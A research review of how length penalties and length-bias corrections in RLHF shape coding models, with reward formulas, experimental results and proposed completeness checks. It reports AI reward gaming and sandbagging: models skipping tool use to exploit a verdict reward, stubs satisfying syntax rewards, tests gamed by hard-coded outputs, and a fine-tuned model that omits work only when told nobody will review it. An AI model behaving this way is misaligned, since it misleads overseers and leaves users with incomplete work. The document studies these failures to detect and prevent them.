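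The placeholder version now receives the highest reward, or ties for it, under every design. Under NVIDIA's, it even receives the bonus for concise, high-quality answers. The two ties show the benefit of applying no penalty below some length, since the model then at least gets no extra reward for omitting code from a file already within that length. But none of the formulas favours the complete file, and none could, because their only inputs are a score and a token count. Weng and colleagues acknowledge this limit when they describe a badly specified quality reward as a separate problem from length control.

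Automatic tests also leave large gaps. Kim and colleagues extracted the requirements from their task descriptions and found that between 28.1 and 37.6 per cent had at least one matching test across the five rounds. The project's existing tests provide some further protection, but Kim and colleagues warn that agents trained this way can make incomplete edits and that a patch can pass the tests and still be wrong.

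A model can quickly stop doing work that its reward does not check, even when the reward has no length term. Deng and colleagues rewarded one version of their model only for correct verdicts. Since 85 per cent of the training programs were faulty, it could do well by rejecting nearly everything. Its average tool calls per run fell from 4.9 to below one, and the share of runs with no tool use rose from 45 per cent to over 70. The training reward kept rising, while accuracy on a separate set of programs stayed between 56 and 58 per cent. In the final design, a correct rejection earns only 0.05 by itself and an input that breaks the program earns 0.75, so the model has to test the program to get most of the reward.

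The reward model in NVIDIA's recipe compares two answers side by side, which may help it detect what a shorter answer lacks when the other is complete. This is a guess, and the comparison would not help if both answers omitted the same thing.

None of the six papers appears to have measured how much content was omitted with and without its length rule. Kim and colleagues came closest by classifying the failed runs of their finished agent. They attributed 13.7 per cent of the runs that never fixed the issue to incomplete implementation, but they did not make the same count for an agent trained without the penalty, and their count includes only omissions that made a test fail. Li and colleagues give one example, from a model trained with Arora and Zanette's reward, in which the reasoning was cut to a single line and the result was wrong. The other evidence consists of accuracy, token counts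 and the verdicts of language-model judges, which often overlook missing content, as Fox and colleagues found with clinical notes.

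## Can length bias be removed from the reward instead of penalised?

Developers usually penalise length to compensate for a reward model that scores long answers too highly. They could instead correct the reward model so that padding doesn't raise the score, which would make a per-token penalty unnecessary. In the earlier file example, the complete version would then score 0.80 and the placeholder version 0.72. Even if the reward model failed to detect the missing code, the two would only tie. Several experiments have reduced length bias in this way, and the trained models were often better as a result. But useful content also adds length, so a correction based on length can remove the reward for useful content as well as for padding. Nearly all the evidence here comes from training on preferences, either RLHF or a related method that needs no reward model.

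### Separating length from quality

*ODIN* splits the reward in two. An ordinary reward model ends in a linear layer, or head, that turns the network's internal features into a score. ODIN puts two heads on the same features, one for quality (r_Q) and one for length (r_L). Their sum has to predict which answer the raters preferred, as in ordinary reward-model training, while a second term in the loss separates them:

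|ρ(r_Q, L)| − ρ(r_L, L)

Here L is the number of tokens and ρ is the Pearson correlation, which measures how closely two quantities follow a straight line. Minimising this term pushes the quality head's correlation with length towards zero and the length head's towards one. A third term keeps the two heads' weights at right angles, so they draw on different features. The developer then discards the length head and trains the policy on r_Q alone.

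The researchers trained this reward model on 22,065 comparisons from OpenAssistant, a set of conversations that volunteers wrote and rated. The rank correlation (Kendall's τ) between the model's scores and response length fell from 0.422 to 0.008, while agreement with the raters on unseen pairs fell only from 70.1 to 69.2 per cent.

They also tested how much tuning could achieve with an ordinary reward model. They used GPT-4 to compare each policy's answers with those of the starting model, a 7-billion-parameter Vicuna, and they compared policies at equal length.

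- A heavier KL term restrained length but also pulled the policy back towards the starting model, and its scores fell.
- Smaller policy updates in PPO raised the best scores by about 2.5 points, on a scale where 50 means parity with the starting model.
- Reusing answers from an older version of the policy made answers longer, contrary to expectation.
- Reward clipping, which caps every score at a fixed maximum and minimum, helped at some settings. A tight cap stopped the policy from learning to write better answers, and clipping also made the other settings harder to choose.
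- A length penalty helped less than ODIN did, as mentioned earlier.

ODIN reached higher scores than the tuned baselines at every average length from 210 tokens upwards, although the baselines had a larger search budget. Eight college students also preferred its answers to those of policies trained with a length penalty when lengths were similar. Their guidelines mentioned the user's intent, clarity, directness and brevity, but did not list completeness separately.

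ODIN's accuracy on different kinds of pair suggests that some length bias remains, even though the correlation between its reward and length is near zero. It matched the raters' preference in 82.4 per cent of pairs where they had preferred the longer answer, but in only 45.4 per cent where they had preferred the shorter. Since the raters preferred the longer answer in 66 per cent of all pairs, ODIN must have scored the longer answer higher in about 73 per cent, compared with about 78 per cent for the ordinary reward model.

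Both results can be true because ODIN measures correlation across answers to different prompts. If long answers mostly belong to prompts where every answer scores low, the overall correlation can be zero even though the longer answer to each prompt still tends to score higher. Policy training depends on comparing answers to the same prompt, and Singhal and colleagues calculated their correlations within prompts.

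### Letting the prompt decide

Some questions deserve longer answers than others. Bu, Huo and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Excess and Deficiency*, therefore keep the length head and add a third head that takes only the prompt as input. Their method, Adaptive Length Bias Mitigation, computes

reward = quality score + w(prompt) · length score

where the third head supplies the weight w. A request for a simple explanation of a broad topic should get a large weight, and a narrow factual question a small one.

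On WebGPT, the ordinary reward model agreed with the raters on 62.2 per cent of pairs, ODIN on 57.9 per cent and the adaptive version on 63.2 per cent. After PPO training, answers averaged 228 tokens with the adaptive reward, 261 with the ordinary reward and 206 with ODIN. GPT-4o preferred the adaptive policy's answers in 37 per cent of comparisons with the ordinary policy, and the ordinary policy's in 28 per cent. When ODIN's policy was compared with the ordinary policy, GPT-4o preferred ODIN's answers in 28 per cent of cases and the ordinary policy's in 31 per cent. The adaptive policy may have done better than ODIN's only because its answers were longer.

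The gain in accuracy did not extend to other base models. With Llama-3-8B, agreement fell from 64.5 per cent for the ordinary reward model to 63.3 for the adaptive one, and with Vicuna-13B from 63.3 to 62.9. With ODIN, agreement fell further in both cases.

Bu and colleagues report separate results for "length-sensitive" and "length-neutral" questions, but they count a question as length-sensitive if the raters preferred the longer answer. Because the split depends on the raters' preference, it cannot show that the third head recognises which questions need length. In a more informative test on four categories of forum question, the reward model's reliance on length roughly followed how strongly human ratings rose with length in each category.

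### Fitting the shape of the bias

A per-token penalty assumes that the undeserved reward grows linearly with length. Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025) first measure the shape of this growth in *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*. They train an ordinary reward model, bias included, and then train a small network to predict that model's score from an answer's length alone. The small network's predictions capture the part of the score that length can account for. In the last stage, they train the reward model to match the raters' preferences while keeping its scores uncorrelated with those predictions. They alternate between the two networks, training each for eight steps at a time, so that the fitted curve keeps up as the bias changes.

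The curve was nearly straight up to about 100 tokens and much flatter beyond, even sloping slightly down in places. A fixed per-token penalty can therefore overcorrect long answers. If a reward model adds one undeserved point over the first 100 tokens and nothing afterwards, a penalty of 0.01 per token cancels the bias for a 100-token answer but subtracts 12 points from a 1,200-token file that gained only one. However, Zhao and colleagues fitted their curve to short dialogue answers, so its shape for source files is unknown.

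They compared bias fitting with an ordinary reward model, a length penalty and ODIN, using each to choose the best of eight answers or to label data for preference training. With Qwen2.5-7B, bias fitting raised the length-controlled win rate over the starting model from 68.3 to 72.6 per cent in best-of-eight selection and from 58.6 to 62.2 per cent in preference training, where average length also fell from 254 tokens to 174. Neither use involves reinforcement learning, which gives a policy many more opportunities to exploit any length bias the correction missed.

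The accuracies in these papers make it possible to calculate how often each reward model scored the longer of two answers higher.

| Preference data | Raters | Ordinary reward model | ODIN | Later method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant, in *ODIN* | 66% | 78% | 73% | |
| WebGPT, in Bu and colleagues | 60% | 74% | 49% | 60% (adaptive) |
| Anthropic dialogues, in Zhao and colleagues | 58% | 65% | 63% | 57% (bias fitting) |

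The ordinary models exaggerate the raters' preference for length in every case. On WebGPT, ODIN overcorrects and removes the preference entirely, which probably explains its loss of accuracy there. The two later methods come close to the raters' rate. But that rate combines deserved and undeserved preference for long answers, and these figures can't separate the two.

### Hiding which answer is longer

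Correlation can miss a length bias when the relationship between reward and length is not a straight line. If a reward model favours medium-length answers over both short and long ones, its scores may have zero correlation with length. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (Li, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) instead uses mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another and is zero only when the two are independent.

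Their method, called DIR, trains a small classifier alongside the reward model. The classifier receives the difference h between the internal features of two answers and has to say whether the preferred one is longer (b = 1) or not (b = 0). If q is the probability it assigns, the estimated information about length in pair i is

log q(bᵢ | hᵢ) − average over all pairs j of log q(bⱼ | hᵢ)

This is the classifier's confidence in the right label minus its average confidence in labels taken from the whole batch. It is zero if the features reveal nothing about which answer is longer. The reward model learns to predict the raters' choices while keeping this quantity low, and a weight λ sets the balance. (The paper prints the term with the opposite sign, presumably a misprint, since that would strengthen the bias.)

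On the benchmark RM-Bench, DIR modestly lowered the correlation between reward and length, from 0.533 to 0.468, the lowest of the methods tested. Squaring the correlations shows that length still accounted for about 22 per cent of the variation in reward, down from 28. The preferred answers in the training data were shorter on average than the rejected ones, so the original bias did not come simply from preferred answers being longer.

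The effects on trained policies look larger. After PPO with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, average accuracy on nine benchmarks was 66.2 per cent, compared with 62.8 for the baseline and 61.4 for a run with a penalty of 0.001 per token. Most of the gain came from TriviaQA, a test of factual questions, where accuracy rose from 32.6 to 55.9 per cent. On the other eight, accuracy rose by an average of 0.9 points. Answers on a chat benchmark shrank from 754 tokens to 679, and a judge model still preferred them slightly more often than the baseline's.

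Raising λ from 1 to 10 removed more of the bias but greatly reduced accuracy on RewardBench, a general test of reward models. On RM-Bench, accuracy rose from 47.9 to 64.4 per cent on the hard pairs but fell from 88.9 to 74.9 per cent on the easy ones, where simple cues usually point to the better answer. Length is evidently a useful cue in some comparisons.

### Correcting the comparisons directly

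Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the policy directly on preference comparisons, without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. It makes the preferred answer more probable relative to the rejected one, measuring both probabilities against those from a frozen reference model.

DPO also inflates length. Park, Ermon and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model on Anthropic's dialogue data, where preferred answers averaged 80 tokens and rejected ones 76. The resulting policy wrote answers about twice as long as either. To prevent this, they replaced the reward r in the usual objective with r − α|y|, where |y| is the answer's length, and worked out the corresponding DPO loss:

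−log σ( β · log[π(y_w)/π_ref(y_w)] − β · log[π(y_l)/π_ref(y_l)] + α(|y_w| − |y_l|) )

Here y_w is the preferred answer, y_l the rejected one, π the policy, π_ref the reference and σ the sigmoid. Only the last term is new. When the preferred answer is longer, it makes the loss smaller before the policy has learned anything, so the pair has less influence on training. At the first step, a pair with answers of equal length has a weight of 0.5. With α = 0.01, one of the values Park and colleagues used, the weight is 0.27 if the preferred answer is 100 tokens longer and 0.73 if it is 100 tokens shorter.

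In these experiments, the method kept answers close in length to the starting model's without significantly changing the win rate at the same β. Compared with ordinary DPO runs that produced answers of similar length, its win rates were higher by close to 20 per cent on dialogue and 15 per cent on summaries. Ordinary DPO reached its best win rate within the first tenth of a pass through the data, while the regularised run kept improving for two full passes.

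When the correction was strong (a large α), DPO's implicit reward, the log-ratio between policy and reference, correlated negatively with length on the training data. On answers the policy itself had written, the reward still increased with length, which explained between 30 and 46 per cent of its variation across the runs examined. A developer who checks only the original preference data can therefore conclude that the bias has gone, or even reversed, when it persists in the policy's own answers.

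This regulariser is also a length penalty, because it is derived from r − α|y|. Suppose a rater correctly prefers the 1,200-token complete file to the 300-token placeholder version. At α = 0.01, that comparison starts with a weight of about 0.0001. If a hurried rater prefers the placeholders, the weight is almost 1, so one such mistake initially counts as much as 8,000 correct judgements. A much smaller α would avoid this, but it would have little effect on the dialogue answers for which Park and colleagues chose their α.

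### Dividing the score by length

The simplest correction in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) is to divide the reward by the response length. For the example file, this gives the complete version 0.80/1,200 and the placeholder version 0.72/300, so the placeholder version scores 3.6 times as high. Dividing by the square root of length is gentler, but the placeholder version still scores 1.8 times as high.

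*GIFT* (Wang, 2025) used the square root in RLHF, and answers became longer. On AlpacaEval, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's answers averaged 1,989 tokens before training, 2,203 after GRPO and 4,291 after GIFT. The 32-billion-parameter version averaged 1,754 tokens before training, 2,369 after GRPO and 3,327 after GIFT.

The rest of the method probably explains this. GIFT samples a group of answers and standardises their corrected scores, as GRPO does. It also standardises DPO's implicit reward for the same answers and trains the policy to make the two sets of values match. The implicit reward is a sum over tokens, which Wang notes favours longer answers. Averaging over tokens would remove that tendency, but Wang rejected it because it lowered accuracy on mathematics with verifiable rewards. Negative scores may also have contributed, since dividing them by length favours longer answers, as with GR³.

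Correcting one term for length therefore does not control answer length if another part of the objective still depends on length. The extra text may have had some value. GIFT's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval was higher than GRPO's, at 48.8 per cent compared with 35.3 for the smaller model and 61.4 compared with 53.1 for the larger.

### When length is the content

Suppose a user asks for a program with five functions of 200 tokens each, and an unbiased reward model gives 0.1 for each function present. Answers with one to five functions score from 0.1 to 0.5 and run from 200 to 1,000 tokens, so score and length have a correlation of exactly 1. A correction that forces the correlation within this group to zero has to remove the whole difference in score between the complete program and the single function. The curve fitted by Zhao and colleagues would predict every score perfectly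 from length, so their method would treat all of the score as bias.

Real data are less extreme. Some long answers are padded and some short ones are complete, so a reward model may learn to distinguish length from completeness. It learns little when the two nearly always go together, as they do when most of a file is routine code. Zhao and colleagues themselves doubt that zero correlation is the right target, since people often have good reasons to prefer detail and sometimes ask for it.

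The adaptive method comes closest to an answer, because its third head could learn that a request for a full file calls for a long response. But its length score would then reward any text that makes the response longer. A file with three functions and long comments could get the same length score as a file with all five functions, and only the quality score could distinguish them.

A lower correlation between reward and length is also not always an improvement. Fein and colleagues report a case where a correction raised it from 0.369 to 0.441, which may be the right direction for a reward model that has come to favour brevity. The policy may also exploit something else once length no longer raises the reward, and *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) argues that correcting a single bias redirects optimisation pressure.

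### How do these methods affect code?

None of these papers appears to have tested whether a policy trained with a corrected reward still writes long code in full. The closest evidence, from reward models, is discouraging. Bu and colleagues tested their reward models, without training them on it, on Stack, a set of technical questions that Singhal and colleagues had also used. The ordinary reward model agreed with users' preferences on 60.7 per cent of pairs, the adaptive one on 59.1 and ODIN on 54.4. Both length corrections reduced agreement, possibly because longer answers to technical questions more often contain the code or explanation needed.

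On the code pairs in RM-Bench, DIR chose the better answer 51.6 per cent of the time at λ = 1 and 52.7 per cent at λ = 10, where guessing would give 50 per cent. Reducing the influence of length does not help much if the reward model has learned so little else that distinguishes good answers from bad ones.

On HumanEval, one of two coding benchmarks used, which has 164 short Python problems with automatic tests, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored 70.1 per cent both at baseline and after PPO with DIR, but 60.4 after PPO with the per-token penalty. This is rare evidence of a length penalty in RLHF harming code, but scores in the same run also fell by eight points on school mathematics and seven on MMLU, so the damage was general. With a second model, the penalty lowered the HumanEval score by only about one point. In a similar test by Li, Cheng and colleagues, the regulariser of Park and colleagues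 did not reduce HumanEval accuracy, which was 65.2 per cent with it and 62.8 with ordinary DPO.

Wang used MBPP, another set of short Python problems. With the smaller model, GIFT scored 62.8 per cent and GRPO scored 62.0, a difference that could easily be noise.

Like Aider's short exercises, both benchmarks consist of small coding tasks, where there is little to leave out and code with a missing part usually fails a test.

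## How can missing code be caught and prevented?

Developers can detect missing functions with a program that inspects the code's structure, without relying on a reward model's overall score for an answer. Developers can also have the model return edits instead of whole files, which removes most of the copying that a length penalty discourages. The training experiments described here used verifiable rewards or supervised fine-tuning (training on example answers). None tested whether a completeness check prevents omissions under a length penalty in RLHF, so several of these measures are only proposals.

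### Telling raters what counts as complete

In its *Model Spec* (2024), a public description of how its models should behave, OpenAI asked for "an immediately usable artifact", such as runnable code, rather than a partial one that the user has to finish. It also discouraged redundant text, which wastes the user's time and the developer's money. These requests don't conflict, because the code that a placeholder replaces isn't redundant. OpenAI intended the document to guide the people who create RLHF data, so their comparisons can teach the reward model both preferences.

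OpenAI (2025) kept both points word for word in its October edition and gave examples. In one, a user asks for a list of every week between 27 November 2023 and 4 May 2024, much like the list GPT-4 Turbo had declined to write for Matthew Wensing. Declining is a violation. In another, a user asks the model to rename all the variables in a Python file that is too long for one message. The model should return the first part and offer to continue. Refusing, or abbreviating the file for the user to fill in, is a violation.

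In the same edition, OpenAI tells models not to repeat substantial parts of the user's request. In 2024, it had warned only against repeating what the assistant had already told the user. When someone pastes in a file and asks for it back with one change, nearly the whole answer repeats the request. The renaming example suggests that OpenAI still wants the full file, but a rater who applied the new rule without considering that example might prefer a shortened one.

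The passage on length is a "Guideline", the lowest of five authority levels listed in OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, so an instruction from a developer or user can override it. The notes on the August 2026 update mention no change to the passage.

A written rule affects a model only if the training data or the reward reflects it. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) presents tests of how well models follow the Model Spec. A developer worried about missing code would need a separate result for long files, since an overall compliance rate could hide failures there.

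### Adding a completeness check to the reward

The length-control designs in the earlier comparison could not favour the complete file when the score missed the omission, because they used only a score and a token count. A completeness check provides a third input. One possible reward, which no published experiment appears to have tested in RLHF, is

R = c · r − λ · L

where c is the share of the required functions that the answer contains. Suppose the 1,200-token file has 12 functions and the placeholder version has three of them. Even if the reward model gives both versions 0.80, the complete file earns 0.68 and the placeholder version 0.25 × 0.80 − 0.03 = 0.17.

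This works only if the check finds the omission. The table shows how five checks would treat a Python file with one method missing.

| Check | Comment in place of the method | Stub with the right name | Method silently absent |
|---|---|---|---|
| File parses | Usually passes | Passes | Passes |
| Tests | Fails only if a test needs the method | Fails only if a test needs the method | Fails only if a test needs the method |
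| Every required name exists | Fails | Passes | Fails |
| Unchanged code matches the original | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Detector for stubs and ellipsis comments | Fails | Fails | Passes |

Coding agents are usually checked with tests. In *Long-Horizon RL Needs Muon* (2026), a patch earns a reward of 1 if it passes two groups of tests and 0 otherwise. One group checks that the patch fixes the issue, and the other checks that it has not broken anything that worked before. A model can game a test by returning the expected value for the tested input without implementing the general case.

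Comparing syntax trees doesn't require tests. Aider's benchmark compares the approximate size of the code, but code that should not change allows an exact comparison:

```python
import ast

def methods(source):
    return {(c.name, m.name): ast.dump(m)
            for c in ast.parse(source).body if isinstance(c, ast.ClassDef)
            for m in c.body if isinstance(m, ast.FunctionDef)}

def damaged(old, new, may_change):
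    before, after = methods(old), methods(new)
    return [name for name in before
            if name not in may_change and after.get(name) != before[name]]
```

The first function records the tree of each method in each class. The second lists every method that is missing or different, except those the task allows the model to change. It would return `save` and `report` if the model from Feron and a co-author stopped after `check` in the hypothetical class described earlier.

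Deciding what belongs in `may_change` is the difficult part. Training penalizes necessary edits if the list is too short, and damage goes undetected if it is too long. New code has no original to match, so a developer would have to rely on tests or a size check instead. A model could pass a size check by adding statements that do nothing. The length penalty is the same for this filler as for real code of the same length, but filler is easier to write.

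Detectors for stubs need to look beyond comments. *Decalage* (2026) examined C++ code written by small language models and classed 27.8 per cent of the functions as stubs. Functions with empty bodies made up 18.2 per cent of all functions, so a search for comments would have missed most of the stubs. Others only printed something, or had a comment such as "in a real implementation" where the logic should have been. With a different prompt, one model wrote fewer empty bodies but more marked placeholders (9.9 per cent of functions instead of 4.8), and its total number of stubs did not clearly change.

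The study used finished models and did not test a length penalty, but a similar substitution could happen in training. If only marked placeholders lower the reward, the model can learn to omit methods without marking the gap. A detector may also flag legitimate code such as abstract methods, which are supposed to have no working body. *Decalage* applies a stricter standard, counting a file as usable only if it compiles and every planned function has a body that is not a stub. At best, only 13.9 per cent of one model's files met this standard, partly because so few compiled.

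### Can cheaper checks do the job?

A minimum length is the simplest safeguard. *Reinforcement learning to improve large language model-based automated code compliance systems* (2026) describes training a model to write code skeletons, with a reward for matching the structure of a reference. An output loses 3 points if it is under 100 tokens and its length differs from the reference's by more than 25 tokens. This discourages nearly empty answers, but a 300-token version of a 1,200-token file would avoid the penalty. A higher minimum would catch that version but would also penalise a complete solution that is shorter than the reference.

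*A Study of Reinforcement Learning Reward for Code Generation* (Ouyang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) compared rewards for code using GRPO on four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. The table gives scores for two of them on HumanEval, a set of short Python problems. Qwen2.5-Coder writes from left to right, while DiffuCoder refines a whole program over several passes.

| Reward | Qwen2.5-Coder | DiffuCoder |
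|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 88.4% | 65.2% |
| Valid syntax | 89.6% | 49.4% |
| Similarity | 86.6% | 68.9% |
| Static checks, without running the code | 85.4% | 67.7% |
| Tests | 91.5% | 59.1% |

Ouyang and colleagues suggest that DiffuCoder may have exploited the syntax reward because that reward is easy to satisfy. A stub would also satisfy it. Across all benchmarks, they found that static checks were the better choice for every model except Qwen2.5-Coder.

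Adding more checks did not always help. When the researchers summed all five of their rewards, Qwen2.5-Coder scored 90.9 per cent, slightly below its score with the test reward alone, and DiffuCoder scored 58.5 per cent. Introducing the rewards in stages reduced the damage to DiffuCoder. None of these runs included a length penalty or measured omissions, but they are a reason to test a completeness check together with the rest of the reward.

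The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a related check used in training Cursor's commercial coding model. Alongside a length penalty, training penalises the model for creating to-do items and leaving them unfinished. The model could avoid the penalty for unfinished items by listing fewer of them, so a list drawn from the user's request would be harder to game.

### Charging for prose but not for code

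A developer could also exempt the requested code and count only the surrounding prose:

R = r − λ · (tokens of prose)

If each version of the example file comes with 100 tokens of explanation, the complete version scores 0.79 and the placeholder version 0.71. If the reward model doesn't detect the omission, both score 0.79. The model no longer gains anything by leaving out code, but the formula doesn't reward including it either. This is also a proposal, and no published experiment appears to have compared it with an ordinary penalty.

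If code is exempt from the length penalty, the model could move its explanations into code comments. Counting comments and documentation strings as prose would prevent this, but would also discourage useful ones. The exemption would also remove the pressure against bloated code, which a length-biased reward model might encourage. A narrower exemption would cover only code copied unchanged from the user's file.

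Published penalties for coding agents tend to include the code. Kim and colleagues count the tokens in tool calls, through which an agent writes files. The Composer 2 penalty is

C(x) = [(1 + kx)^(1−q) − 1] / [k(1 − q)]

where k and q set the curvature and x is a weighted combination of reasoning, tool-call, tool-output and final-message tokens, plus the numbers of calls and turns. Each extra unit of x costs (1 + kx)^(−q). With x in thousands, k = 1 and q = 0.5 (illustrative values), a unit added at x = 8 costs a third as much as one added at the start. Leaving a function out of a long run therefore saves less than leaving it out of a short one. Setting the weight on tool-call tokens to zero would exempt most of the agent's code, but also its other commands.

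*Long-Horizon RL Needs Muon* penalizes length separately in each turn and exempts the last turn used for training. The exemption probably doesn't prevent missing code, because agents usually write files in earlier turns. But the penalty reaches its maximum for responses over 2,048 tokens, so an agent can reduce it by writing a long file over several turns, without omitting any code.

### Asking for edits instead of whole files

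When a user wants a small change to a large file, the model can return only the change, and a tool can apply it to the original. Suppose the change to the 1,200-token example file takes 200 tokens as an edit and still scores 0.80. At the same penalty weight, it earns 0.78, compared with 0.68 for the whole file and 0.69 for the placeholder version, and the shortest answer is now also complete. The tool keeps any methods the edit leaves out, so the omission that Feron and a co-author saw would do no harm.

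Aider provides the best-known evidence that the format matters. Switching from SEARCH/REPLACE blocks to unified diffs raised GPT-4 Turbo's score on the refactoring benchmark from 20 to 61 per cent and cut the number of tasks with lazy comments from 12 to 4. Gauthier suggests that the model is less likely to leave informal notes such as "add logic here" in a diff because a diff resembles data for a program to read.

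The model passed about 36 more tasks but wrote lazy comments on only eight fewer, so fewer lazy comments can't explain most of the gain. Much of it probably came from edits that applied correctly. Aider asked the model to replace whole blocks of code together, and without that instruction, editing errors rose by 30 to 50 per cent. Avoiding copied text can't explain the gain, since SEARCH/REPLACE blocks also contain only the edited parts.

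Some users had recommended telling the model that they were blind, had no hands, would tip $2,000 and were traumatised by truncated code. Adding these emotional appeals to the prompt lowered the benchmark score with both edit formats.

The best format depends on the model. *Diff-XYZ* (Glukhov, Bogomolov and colleagues, 2025) gave models the old and new versions of 1,000 real files and asked for the edit that turns the old version into the new one. GPT-4.1's edits exactly reproduced the new file 95 per cent of the time in a search-and-replace format and 81 per cent with unified diffs. The much smaller GPT-4.1 nano did better with unified diffs, succeeding 50 per cent of the time, against 7 per cent with search-and-replace. Aider's 2023 result is therefore a poor guide to which format a developer should use today.

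Edits also don't help with new code, which the model still has to write in full. And an edit can delete a working method by replacing it with a comment, just as a shortened file can.

### Testing a brevity change before release

Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes how an instruction to be brief made its coding tool worse, even though the instruction had passed weeks of internal tests. In April 2026, the company added a line to the tool's system prompt that limited text between tool calls to 25 words and final responses to 100 words, unless the task needed more detail. After users complained, Anthropic removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of tests. One test showed a 3 per cent drop for two models, and the company withdrew the line four days after its release.

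Anthropic's length limits were an instruction in the prompt, not a length penalty in training. Anthropic could delete the instruction without changing the model, whereas undoing a trained habit takes more training or a return to an older version. Anthropic also trained the model to be less verbose, but it attributes the problem to the prompt. It does not report that any code was missing. Still, the limits applied to prose and not to the code in tool calls, which suggests that a penalty on prose alone could also affect an agent's work.

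Changes to the model itself can also have unexpected effects. In June 2025, OpenAI withdrew a version of o4-mini that was intended to improve response length. It had been released less than a week earlier, and automated monitoring had detected more content flags. OpenAI did not explain the connection in its release notes.

A developer can catch missing code by giving the model the same long tasks before and after a brevity change and comparing the results task by task. Suppose the old version completes 480 of 500 tasks and the new one 465, a drop of three percentage points. If 18 tasks were complete only before the change and 3 only after it, the difference of 15 is about 3.3 standard errors (15/√21). Comparing the two totals as if they came from separate sets of tasks would give only about 2.1. To isolate the effect of a length penalty, the developer also needs to train both versions the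 same way apart from the penalty.

A scoring rule from Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, would suit such a test. If the user requests N items and the model completes K, the laziness score is

min(100, 250 · (N − K)/N)

so a model that writes 10 of 12 requested functions scores 42. Placeholders and remarks such as "same pattern" do not count as completed items, and silent omissions count the same as announced ones. The rule excludes answers that a token limit cut short.

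### Omissions that appear only in some contexts

Kane and colleagues used this rule to study a model that skipped work only under certain conditions. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on lists of 8 to 14 simple tasks. The model learned to complete only about 25 to 60 per cent of the list when the system prompt indicated that nobody would review the answers, and to finish the list otherwise. A control model learned to finish in both cases. They used supervised training with no length penalty.

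The researchers then tried ten ways of exposing the laziness without the trigger, such as writing the start of the model's answer or having the model play a different character. With 100 samples per method, a judge model could not distinguish the lazy model from the control. Counting completed items under a triggering prompt should reveal the difference, but a tester would first have to think of the trigger.

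They had more success when they fine-tuned both models on 450 openly lazy answers, updating only a small random share of the trainable parameters. The model with hidden laziness became lazy in general faster than the control. For most of the behaviours in the study, this method worked best when they updated 3 to 10 per cent of the parameters, but laziness needed 10 to 50 per cent. In a separate comparison where they updated 5 per cent, even the model with hidden laziness struggled to learn the openly lazy answers.

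The method requires examples of the suspected behaviour and a way to fine-tune the model. Kane and colleagues did not establish how often it gives false alarms or misses a hidden behaviour, and nobody appears to have tried it on a model trained with a length penalty.

Such a model can also omit code only in certain contexts, without any deliberate trigger. In the refactoring test by Feron and a co-author, the model included the missing methods when a later method needed an edit. A release test should therefore vary where the edits fall, how much unchanged code follows them and whether the prompt mentions review.
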